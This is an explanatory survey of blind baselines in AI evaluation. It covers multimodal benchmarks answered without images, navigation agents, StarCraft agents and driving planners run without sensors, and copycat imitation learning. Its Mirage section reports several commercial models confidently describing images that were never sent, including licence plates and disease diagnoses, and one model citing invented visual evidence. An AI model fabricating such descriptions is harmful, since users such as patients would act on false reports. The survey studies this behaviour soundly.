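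The designers then revise the benchmark. They can remove the questions with the highest bias scores in batches, recomputing all the scores after each batch because removing some questions changes how predictable the others are. They stop when they reach a limit on removals or no remaining question scores above a threshold. They can also rewrite questions or collect more varied answers. A simpler version of the test uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on hand-made features of the questions. It runs in seconds and shows which cues matter. For questions about an object's size, almost all of the forest's predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object, because objects of the same kind, such as dishwashers, are often about the same size.

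| Benchmark | Blind Qwen2-7B before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the other parts | Gain | Blind GPT-4o (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates. VSI-Bench's questions cover the number, size and position of objects in videos of rooms, and more than half of its counting answers are "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, "books" is the answer to 60 of the 64 that include books, and "bookcase" is never the answer to the 42 that include a bookcase.

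MMMU, a set of college-level questions about figures from many subjects, shows the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning on its questions improved Qwen2-7B's score little, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of them without the figures, probably using knowledge from pre-training. The MMMU result depends somewhat on the measure, and the gain from fine-tuning is 5.4 points when measured by how often the model's first choice was correct. A blind test without fine-tuning would not reveal this difference between kinds of shortcut. Before fine-tuning, the blind model scored close to 25% both on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and on MMStar, whose makers selected questions that need the image. Fine-tuning then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

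A high bias score shows only that a shortcut exists, because the models being evaluated don't train on the test answers. But they can learn the same patterns from similar questions. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the scores with the videos might have concluded that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

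To repair VSI-Bench, they used hand-written filters that removed 54% of its questions. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its sighted score from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed equally many questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 on average, which is good evidence that the filters picked out the right questions. The automatic procedure widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. On MMMU, where the test had found little to remove, taking out the 100 highest-ranked questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, which was within the range produced by 1,000 random removals. The filtered VSI-Bench is also a different test from the original, because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

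### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

The studies so far tested whether a model could answer without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models notice that the image is missing. Its question set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates, all sent without images. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered more than 60% of the questions on average as though they had an image. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas license plate with the number BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

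Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. They had GPT-5 check each response for a mention of the missing image or a sign of uncertainty, and counted responses with neither as mirages. The mirage rate could therefore include confident answers that describe nothing visual. It rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

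The invented medical images tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times each for a diagnosis from a brain scan, a chest X-ray, a heart trace, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole, without attaching any of them. Diseases together were more common than normal findings and refusals, and the frequent diagnoses included heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, but the same error can occur in an agent's workflow if an upload fails and the request still lists the image. The agent may then receive a diagnosis, such as melanoma, that isn't based on any image.

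### Blind scores on medical and academic benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images or videos from six benchmarks and ran four models on the questions. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their sighted scores, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. These figures are naive retention and include lucky guesses. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the paper also gives the number of correct blind answers, so the scores can be set beside chance:

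| Blind / sighted accuracy (%) | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

All nine blind scores are well above chance, though after subtracting chance the retention is between 25% and 64%. By these counts, the blind score was larger than the improvement from adding images in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, although Asadi and colleagues write that it was larger in all of them. Both exceptions are from Gemini-3-Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA, compared with a blind score of 32.1, and 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM, compared with 37.9. It had the lowest blind score and the highest sighted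 score on all three benchmarks, and so gained the most from the images.

The scores on MMMU-Pro are surprising because its makers began by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer. Newer models could evidently answer many of the remaining questions without the images. They may have more relevant knowledge, or their training data may have included the questions. Asadi and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark, as the prompts in the main experiment did.

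Less selective benchmarks are even easier to answer without the images. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller commercial and open models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 18 image benchmarks with the images removed. The models averaged 51.2% accuracy on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams.

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a baseline that could not process images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat all the large multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received.

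This result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions and options give away many of the answers. The small model had learned how the benchmark's makers write questions by training on those 100,000 questions. The large models had not trained on them and may have used the X-rays for whatever they got right, so the result is weak evidence about those models. The radiologists had not practiced on the questions either, and they were reading the X-rays.

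### Asking a model to guess

An evaluator who removes the image has to decide whether to tell the model. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both ways. They first used the normal prompt without the image, then added a guessing instruction, which told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give its reason. GPT-5.1 was less accurate with the guessing instruction on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23, higher with it in 5, and tied in 2.

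Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if there were an image, and reasons more cautiously from the text when it is told there is none. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it compared only the answers and used a single model. The added instruction might also have made the model put less effort into each question. Whatever the cause, many benchmark designers will miss some questions that don't need the image, because they look for them by asking a model to guess.

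### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for comparing models on questions that need the image. They run every model without images, remove each question that any model answered correctly, and then run all the models with images on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

Many of these removals could be due to luck. The following calculation is not in the paper. If $n$ models guess independently and at random among $m$ options, the probability that at least one of them is right is

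$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^n.$$

If three models guess at random, the chance that at least one answers correctly is 48.8% for a question with five options, 57.8% with four, and 87.5% for a yes-or-no question. A filter that removes every question at least one model gets right would therefore remove about half or more of any multiple-choice test with five or fewer options, even if every question needed the image.

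| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Options | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Removed by B-Clean | 802 | 1,486 | 1,302 |
| Expected removals with three random guessers | 508 | 976 | 1,000 |
| Left after B-Clean | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Expected to be left if the models' blind successes were unrelated | 219 | 354 | 251 |

The last row uses the models' actual blind scores but assumes that their successes on each question are independent. On MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, many more questions survived than this assumption predicts, so the models tended to succeed on the same questions. Shared clues or memorized questions could explain this. On MicroVQA, the numbers are close because the models' successes overlapped only slightly more than independent successes would, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

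The method can also push later scores below chance. Suppose a model ignores images completely and always gives the same answer to the same question. On 100 questions with five options, it gets about 20 right by luck. B-Clean removes those 20. When the model repeats its answers on the other 80, this time with images, it scores zero. More generally, suppose a model solves a share $v$ of the surviving questions by using the image. On the others it repeats its blind answer with probability $r$, and otherwise picks one of the five options at random. Its expected score is

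$$v + (1-v)\,\frac{1-r}{5}.$$

GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA and 15.4% after cleaning, which is less than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The formula gives 15.4% for a model that never uses the image and repeats 23% of its blind answers, but also for one that solves 15.4% of the questions from the image and repeats its blind answer on the rest. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these two models. It is also based on only 37 correct answers out of 240, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 21%, so the model's true accuracy may not be below chance.

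The other two models scored 23.2% and 22.1% on the cleaned MicroVQA. Gemini-3-Pro also scored low, but the removed questions suggest that it can interpret microscope images. With images, it answered about 717 of the 1,042 original questions correctly. About 56 of these were among the 240 that survived, so about 661 were among the 802 that B-Clean removed. Without images, it answered only 335 of those 802 correctly. It therefore answered about 326 more of the removed questions correctly with images than without, and B-Clean had often removed questions because another model answered them without images.

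The surviving questions may be unusual in other ways. Some will have wording that points to the wrong answer. Some will have a wrong answer key, since a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong and the question stays in the test. Such defects can be common among very hard questions. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions in their collection that none of 12 sighted models could answer, and 27.8% of those were faulty.

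Asadi and colleagues warn that scores after cleaning are only good for comparing the models that took part. The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which they see as a sign that shortcuts had distorted the original ranking. Both changes were swaps between second and third place, and the margins, about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, are so small that the swaps could easily be due to chance.

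The result also depends on which models are used, because adding a model can only remove more questions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, raise this problem for any method that judges questions only by models' responses. Responses from a narrow set of models may reflect those models' strengths more than what a question requires. The paper's method combines the responses with a separate estimate of how much information about the answer the text and the image each contain.

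Averaging over repeated answers is a simpler improvement. Yuan and colleagues collected eight blind answers from each of their five models and removed a question only if more than half of the 40 answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. If all 40 answers were independent random guesses among four options, this rule would remove about 2 questions in 10,000. If each model instead made one random guess and repeated it eight times, the rule would remove about 10%. B-Clean would remove 58% with three random guessers. In practice, Yuan and colleagues' rule removed 40.7% of the questions in the 18 benchmarks. After further filters for very easy and faulty questions, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). Questions that don't need the image had inflated most models' scores by similar amounts.

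### Newer benchmarks with low blind scores

Some designers have made questions that current models can rarely answer without the image. For *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had people write 2,366 questions about pictures related to Polish culture and language, and revised or dropped the ones that models could answer from the text alone. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% with the image and 52.2% without it, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 80.5% to 48.3%. Dividing GPT-5.4's blind score by its score with the image would give a naive retention of 66%, although the blind score was only two points above chance.

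Kołos and colleagues presented the multiple-choice options in every rotated order and gave credit only if the model chose correctly each time. They put the score of a random guesser at 0.38%, but that assumes the guesser picks a new letter each time. A blind model that chooses the option it finds most plausible in every order will be right about once in four questions, even if its preference has nothing to do with the truth. By that standard, GPT-5.4's blind score of 24.0% is close to chance, and the highest blind score among the leading models, 29.1% for Qwen3.5-397B, is only slightly above it.

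Kołos and colleagues also tested models on the image and options without the question. GPT-5.4 still scored 47.7% on the multiple-choice part, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 56.0%, only ten points below its score with the question. Often only one option fitted the image. So although the benchmark can detect models that ignore the image, it is less able to detect those that ignore the question.

Written answers leave less room for guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about things a picture or video implies without showing, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% correctly. GPT-6-astra, the best of the 25 models tested, scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. In three attempts without them, it answered 67 questions correctly at least once but only 4 every time. Guo and colleagues note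 that these correct answers were concentrated in questions with two possible answers. For example, it correctly said that a rower had passed behind another boat, then gave the opposite answer on the next two attempts.

The 6.6% probably understates what the model could have guessed. For the blind run, Guo and colleagues instructed it in the system prompt to say when it lacked information rather than guess. GPT-5.1's accuracy had already dropped under a prompt that encouraged guessing. Even when told not to guess, GPT-6-astra sometimes invented visual details. One question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the answer. The model answered that it was probably a flash flood or mudflow, which the question strongly suggests, and cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence.

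## Navigation, StarCraft and driving without sensors

An agent that walks through a house or drives a car acts many times in a row, whereas a model that answers questions about photographs acts once per photograph. This gives the agent other ways to act without using its sensors. It can use its last action as a clue to its next one, because an agent that has just turned right seldom turns left next. If the environment behaves the same way in every run, the agent can also memorize a list of actions that once succeeded and repeat it.

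### Following directions without looking

In the Room-to-Room task, an agent moves through images of a real house by following written directions such as "walk past the bar and turn right". Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (*Shifting the Baseline*, 2018) trained the same network four times: with both images and directions, with images only, with directions only, and with neither. They replaced the missing inputs with zeros. Every version still received its previous action and a list of currently possible moves.

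They also compared two training methods. In teacher forcing, the agent makes the correct move at every step of training, whatever it predicted, so it sees only the correct route. In student forcing, the agent samples each move from its own predictions and learns which move would have put it on the shortest path to the goal.

| Routes completed in unfamiliar houses (%) | Teacher forcing | Student forcing |
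|---|---|---|
| Images and directions | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| Directions only | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| Images only | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| Neither | 17.1 | 3.2 |
| Random direction, then up to five steps forward | 16.3 | 16.3 |

With teacher forcing, the agent did better in unfamiliar houses without images than with them. In the houses it had trained in, images helped (27.1% against 23.0%). Thomason and colleagues suggest that the scenes vary so much that images of a new house added more noise than useful information. With student forcing, images helped in unfamiliar houses, perhaps because the agent saw more of each house during training. But its 21.8% with images was no better than the 22.1% that the teacher-forced agent achieved without them.

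None of these agents was completely blind. "Forward" disappears from the list of possible moves when a wall is in the way, so even the agent without images or directions could detect walls. It could also learn typical route patterns, such as how many steps people usually take before turning. An evaluator who removes the camera but keeps such a list removes only part of the sensory evidence.

The input an agent can do without depends on the task. In a second test, the agent had to approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave in a simulated kitchen. In familiar kitchens it succeeded 77.7% of the time with both inputs, 35.6% with images only and 4.0% with the instruction only. Thomason and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report one score without vision and one without language, because many papers had removed only one of the two.

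### Answering questions about a house without entering it

In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and has to find the car before it answers. Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, trained a simple classifier on the questions alone. It averaged the word vectors in each question and chose an answer from the result. It got 50.3% of the test questions right, compared with 17.2% for always giving the most common answer.

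The test used new houses, but 927 of its 933 questions, which a program had written from templates, also appeared in the training set. Even after the dataset's makers removed questions with very predictable answers, grey was the right answer to half the questions about the color of a bathtub. IQUAD V1, another dataset that Thomason and colleagues tested, avoids this predictability by arranging its scenes at random. On that dataset, a model given only the question scored 41.7%, exactly chance, and one given both inputs scored 88.3%.

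Navigating agents beat the blindfold classifier only when they started very close to the object. Anand and colleagues conclude that these agents made poor use of what they saw. A visual model given the last five images from a perfect route to the object scored about 56%, only six points more than the blindfold classifier, so navigation was not the only weakness. However, some of those images may have shown the object badly.

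Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, replied that answer accuracy is not enough to judge an agent that has to look for something, so they also measured how much closer the agent got to the object. The blindfold classifier cannot move, so they credited it with random movement. They tested two existing agents, PACMAN and NMC, and a simpler one of their own, from starting points 10, 30 or 50 moves from the object.

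| | Correct answers (%), from 10 / 30 / 50 moves | Meters closer to the object, from 10 / 30 / 50 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Blindfold classifier | 50.3 / 50.3 / 50.3 | −0.02 / −0.13 / −0.44 |
| PACMAN | 50.2 / 42.3 / 40.8 | 0.10 / 0.65 / 1.51 |
| NMC | 53.6 / 46.2 / 44.3 | 0.09 / 1.15 / 1.70 |
| Wu and colleagues' agent | 52.9 / 48.0 / 47.3 | 0.23 / 1.48 / 2.36 |

The second column distinguishes an agent that searches for the object from a classifier that guesses the answer. Wu and colleagues argue that good navigation also "lends credibility" to an agent's answers, which is doubtful. When their agent starts 50 moves from the object, the average distance is 11 meters. It covers about a fifth of that, usually stops without having seen the object, and then answers less accurately than the classifier. In one of their examples, PACMAN gives the right answer while standing far from the object. Even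 an agent that walks up to the car could still answer from the question alone. Separate scores for navigation and answering can't rule this out, but repainting the car and running the agent again could.

### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 small battle scenarios from the game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the team fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. By 2022, the best learning methods won nearly every time in most scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents needed to observe the battle to win. They trained agents that received only the current timestep and their own identity. Such agents follow an open-loop policy, meaning their actions don't depend on what they observe while acting.

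When trained with the MAPPO learning algorithm, these agents did as well as sighted ones in several scenarios, including one with three stalkers and five zealots on each side. In others they won often, though less often than sighted agents. Ellis and colleagues then tried a second algorithm, QMIX, on the scenarios that MAPPO had not completely solved. Both algorithms failed in only four of the 14 scenarios.

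This is possible because the battles hardly vary. Suppose that every battle starts in the same state $s_0$ and that the next state follows with certainty from the current state and the team's actions:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose a perfect team that sees everything plays one battle, and its actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ are recorded in a list for each agent. In the next battle, the same actions lead from $s_0$ through the same states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ to the end. A team that reads its actions from these lists therefore wins whenever the perfect team wins. Each agent needs the timestep to find its place in the list and its identity to know which list is its own. By the formula for the value of an observation, observations in such a game have zero value, however much a particular agent depends on them.

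The argument guarantees only that a winning list exists, and a learning algorithm may not find it. The four scenarios in which no open-loop policy succeeded could therefore be unpredictable or just difficult. One of them, in which six units must block a corridor against 24 enemies, requires an unusual strategy that blind agents may never have encountered in training.

Ellis and colleagues also hid all the observations from a trained QMIX team's value function, which estimates how much reward the team will still collect. They could predict its estimates from the timestep alone with an error of 5% to 10% during most of a battle. This confirms that the battles follow a regular course, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agents need their observations. The best action may be worth only slightly more than the second best, so an error of 5% could hide the difference.

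SMACv2 addresses this by drawing new teams and starting positions for every battle. Each unit is one of three types, so a team of five can have $3^5 = 243$ line-ups, not counting starting positions. In some battles the enemies mirror the team's starting positions, and in others they surround the team. Units also have their true ranges from the game, so different types have to fight differently. A fixed list of actions can suit only a few of these battles. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps, including those where agents that received observations often won.

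With random starts, an agent has to look at least once, but it may not have to keep looking, because if the game is otherwise predictable, it could plan the whole battle from the first frame. Testing whether an agent keeps using its observations would require changing something mid-battle or freezing its view after the first few steps.

### Planning a drive from the speedometer

Blind planners for cars have also matched sighted ones. The nuScenes dataset contains about 1,000 recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, with images from cameras all around the car. Researchers use it to train planners, which propose a path for the next three seconds. They usually score a planner by its L2 error, the distance in meters between the proposed position and where the human driver actually was at that moment.

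In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built AD-MLP, a small network that uses no cameras. Its input is 21 numbers giving the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based planner they compared it with. With only the recent path as input, the error was 0.97 meters. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then adding speed reduced it to 0.35, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29. The command reveals part of the car's future path, because the researchers followed common practice and set it to "left" or "right" when the recorded car moved more than two meters sideways in the next three seconds.

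In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected to using the car's recent path as an input because a human driver, not the planner, had produced it. Their blind planner, Ego-MLP, uses only the command and the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, which they call its ego status. They compared Ego-MLP with camera-based planners that either did or did not receive ego status, and added a measure of how often the planned path hits the edge of the road.

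| | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

On the two older measures, the blind planner is about as good as the best sighted ones. Even driving straight on at the current speed gives a smaller error than the two camera-only planners. The main reason is that the car is going straight in 73.9% of the data, where continuing as before is nearly always right. Turns make up only about 13% of the test, so a planner that handles them badly loses little. UniAD, with or without ego status, does beat the blind planner on curb collisions, but this measure is also flawed because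 a car that stands still hits no curbs.

The collision figures in the earlier study were too coarse to be very informative. Zhai and colleagues found that the standard method, which divides the road into half-meter squares, counts collisions on about 2% of the paths that human drivers had driven, roughly ten times the rates it was supposed to compare. The gap between AD-MLP and VAD, 0.19% against 0.14%, came from two or three of 4,819 cases.

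Li and colleagues then ran VAD, which had been trained with both inputs, on blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters, and they describe its planning as largely unaffected. However, collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and curb collisions from 2.47% to 3.71%. The images made no difference most of the time, but they evidently mattered in the rare cases where there was something to hit.

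Falsifying the speed had a much larger effect. The error rose to 3.19 meters when the researchers halved the speed reading and to 6.16 meters when they set it to zero. Comparing this with blank images isn't quite fair to the planner, because a false speed is misleading and a blank image only lacks information. A fairer comparison would use false images, such as a clear road in place of a stopped truck.

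### Scoring against a recording

The nuScenes studies use open-loop evaluation, in which the planner proposes a path and the evaluator compares it with the recorded one. The car never follows the proposed path, so the planner starts each step from where the human driver was. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator carries out the plan, and the planner has to continue from the resulting situation.

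"Open-loop" can describe either an agent's policy or the way it is tested, and the two are easy to confuse. Ellis and colleagues tested open-loop policies in closed loop, because the agents' actions affected the battles. UniAD's policy isn't open-loop, because it uses camera input, but nuScenes evaluates it in open loop. Ego-MLP doesn't observe the road, but it does react to the car's own speed.

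A recording also makes the car's speed and acceleration unusually informative, because they soon reflect what the human driver saw. If a child runs into the road and the driver brakes, a blind planner can match the human path by continuing the braking. If the planner were driving, nobody would have started to brake. Li and colleagues' objection to the recorded path therefore also applies to the recorded speed and acceleration.

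Zhai and colleagues call their planner, AD-MLP, an impractical toy, and closed-loop tests support this. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short simulated routes, each with one dangerous situation. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) lists AD-MLP with a driving score of 18.05 out of 100 and no route completed successfully. The paper's camera-based system scores 86.97 and succeeds on 72% of the routes, though it was trained in some of the same simulated towns and learned from a better demonstrator than many older systems.

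Closed-loop testing may not be the only reason the blind planner was exposed. *ReAL-AD* (2025) reports that AD-MLP's open-loop error on Bench2Drive is 3.39 meters. On another simulated benchmark, *DriveE2E* (2025) reports an open-loop error of 8.36 meters for AD-MLP and about 1 meter for three camera-based planners. In DriveE2E's closed-loop tests, AD-MLP succeeded in 1% of cases and UniAD in 47%. On both benchmarks, the traffic situations were varied enough to expose a planner without cameras, even when the evaluator only compared its paths with recordings.

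Ranking planners that use sensor data is harder. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results and found no significant correlation between closed-loop driving score and L2 error, which measures how far a planned path is from the one a human drove. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs it lists give −0.14. With so few systems, neither figure rules out a useful relationship. A newer open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks proposed paths for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight systems. Open-loop tests thus seem to predict driving better when they check a path for safety than when they measure its similarity to a human's.

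Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, repeated the false-speed experiment in both kinds of test. Halving VAD's speed reading raised its L2 error fivefold, from 0.61 to 3.05 meters, but lowered its driving score on Bench2Drive only from 44.4 to 41.2. The planner was probably proposing a different speed from the human driver's, which greatly increases L2 error but often does no harm. A speed reading of zero made results much worse in both tests and cut the driving score to 14.6. VAD therefore does depend on its speed reading, but L2 error exaggerates how much this affects its driving.

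Tang and colleagues' own planner, AdaptiveAD, makes one plan from the scene without ego status and another with it, then combines them. It kept 40% of its driving score when the speed reading was zero, compared with VAD's 33%. When the reading was half the true speed, both kept 93%. This is a modest improvement in robustness, smaller than the paper's description suggests.

The car's speed can still be a useful input. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners with and without ego status in the nuPlan simulator. A planner trained by imitating recordings scored 61.3 without it and 54.8 with it, while one trained by closed-loop reinforcement learning scored 78.8 without it and 90.4 with it. In closed-loop training, the speed results from the planner's own decisions, and the planner is rewarded for copying it only if that leads to good driving.

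More recent work has tested whether planners respond to the right objects. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed detected objects one at a time from the input of SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, and measured how far the planned path moved. Objects that could affect the car, such as a vehicle ahead, had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. In some frames, though, removing an irrelevant object moved the path as far as removing a relevant one. Removing the irrelevant objects changed the L2 error, the standard score, by less than 0.1 meters, so that score would not have revealed the problem. A geometric rule classified objects as irrelevant mostly by their position and movement, and it may have misjudged some.

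A camera can also add little because the planner already has the same information. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) added a camera image to planners that already received a description of the scene from the simulator, and most performed slightly worse. On NAVSIM, which uses real images, three of five planners improved. A blind score for planners like these doesn't measure whether they can perceive the road, because they still get the scene description from the simulator.

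### Imitators that repeat their last action

The link between a car's speed and its next movement is one case of a more general problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns to choose the action a demonstrator chose. The agent can mistake something that merely accompanies an action for the reason for it, which is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. An agent that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. It predicts the demonstrator's braking very well, but when it drives by itself the light stays off and it never brakes. An agent that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrians in front of the car.

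They reproduced the effect in video games by printing the previous action as a small number on the screen. In Pong, agents that could see the number predicted the demonstrator's moves better than agents that could not, but they scored fewer points when they played. de Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V:

| | Error in predicting the demonstrator (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
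|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The extra input improved the prediction and made the driving worse. An evaluator who had only the recordings would have chosen the wrong agent.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common form of causal confusion, which they call the copycat problem. A car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. An agent that always repeats the demonstrator's previous action is right at every step except the one where the light changes. If a recording has $N$ steps and the demonstrator changes action $k$ times, the copycat's accuracy is

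$$1 - \frac{k}{N}.$$

In one minute of driving with ten decisions per second and one change of action, an agent that always repeats the previous action matches the demonstrator on 599 of 600 steps, or 99.8%. In a real car, the same agent would wait at the light forever, because its own previous action would always be to brake. An evaluator could detect this by scoring only the steps where the demonstrator changes action, on which the agent gets 0%.

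The problem arises when the demonstrator's actions change little from one moment to the next and the agent can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two successive camera images are enough, since they show whether the car is moving. To test for this problem, Wen and colleagues trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks, such as hopping and walking, with two successive observations as input. The researchers then predicted each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the demonstrator's in all six tasks. In the hopping task, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. Imitators whose actions were more predictable from their earlier ones tended to earn less reward.

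This is suggestive, but an agent can be predictable for other reasons. One that has fallen over or never started moving is easy to predict, whatever made it fail. The second observation also didn't make things worse overall in these tasks. In five of the six, imitators with two observations earned more reward than imitators with one, because a single observation did not include the speed of the robot's joints. The imitators with two observations still fell far short of the demonstrator.

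Deleting the past is therefore a poor remedy. Wen and colleagues instead trained the imitator together with an opponent, a second network that tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the imitator's internal summary of its observations, $e_t$. The imitator learns to make this difficult. Because the previous action is often also the right next action, the opponent is told the correct next action $a_t$ as well. In effect, the training maximizes

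$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t),$$

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the summary and the next action are known. The imitator has no reason to discard what the two actions share and loses only the surplus. A further penalty discourages it from storing other unnecessary details.

The full method raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296 in the walking task and from 293 to 1,086 in the hopping task. The demonstrator earned 2,428 and 1,780. In the hopping task, the version without the extra penalty was about ten times worse than the ordinary imitator at predicting the demonstrator's next action on new recordings, yet it earned more than twice the reward. The method did not significantly improve results when the observations were images. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) later reported better results with images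 than earlier remedies had achieved.

De Haan and colleagues proposed searching for the inputs that matter. They train one network on random subsets of its inputs, along with a signal marking which ones are missing. Then they run it with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward or agrees best with an expert's advice. This uses input ablation to choose a policy as well as to test one. However, $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets, and the method needs inputs that correspond to separate facts about the world, but the pixels of an image do not correspond to such facts.

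DAgger is a more general remedy. The imitator acts, and the demonstrator then provides the action the imitator should have taken in each situation it reached. With 1,000 queries to the demonstrator, the imitator got a reward of 2,170 in the walking task, close to the demonstrator's. But the demonstrator has to answer every query, and an imitator driving a car can get into dangerous situations.

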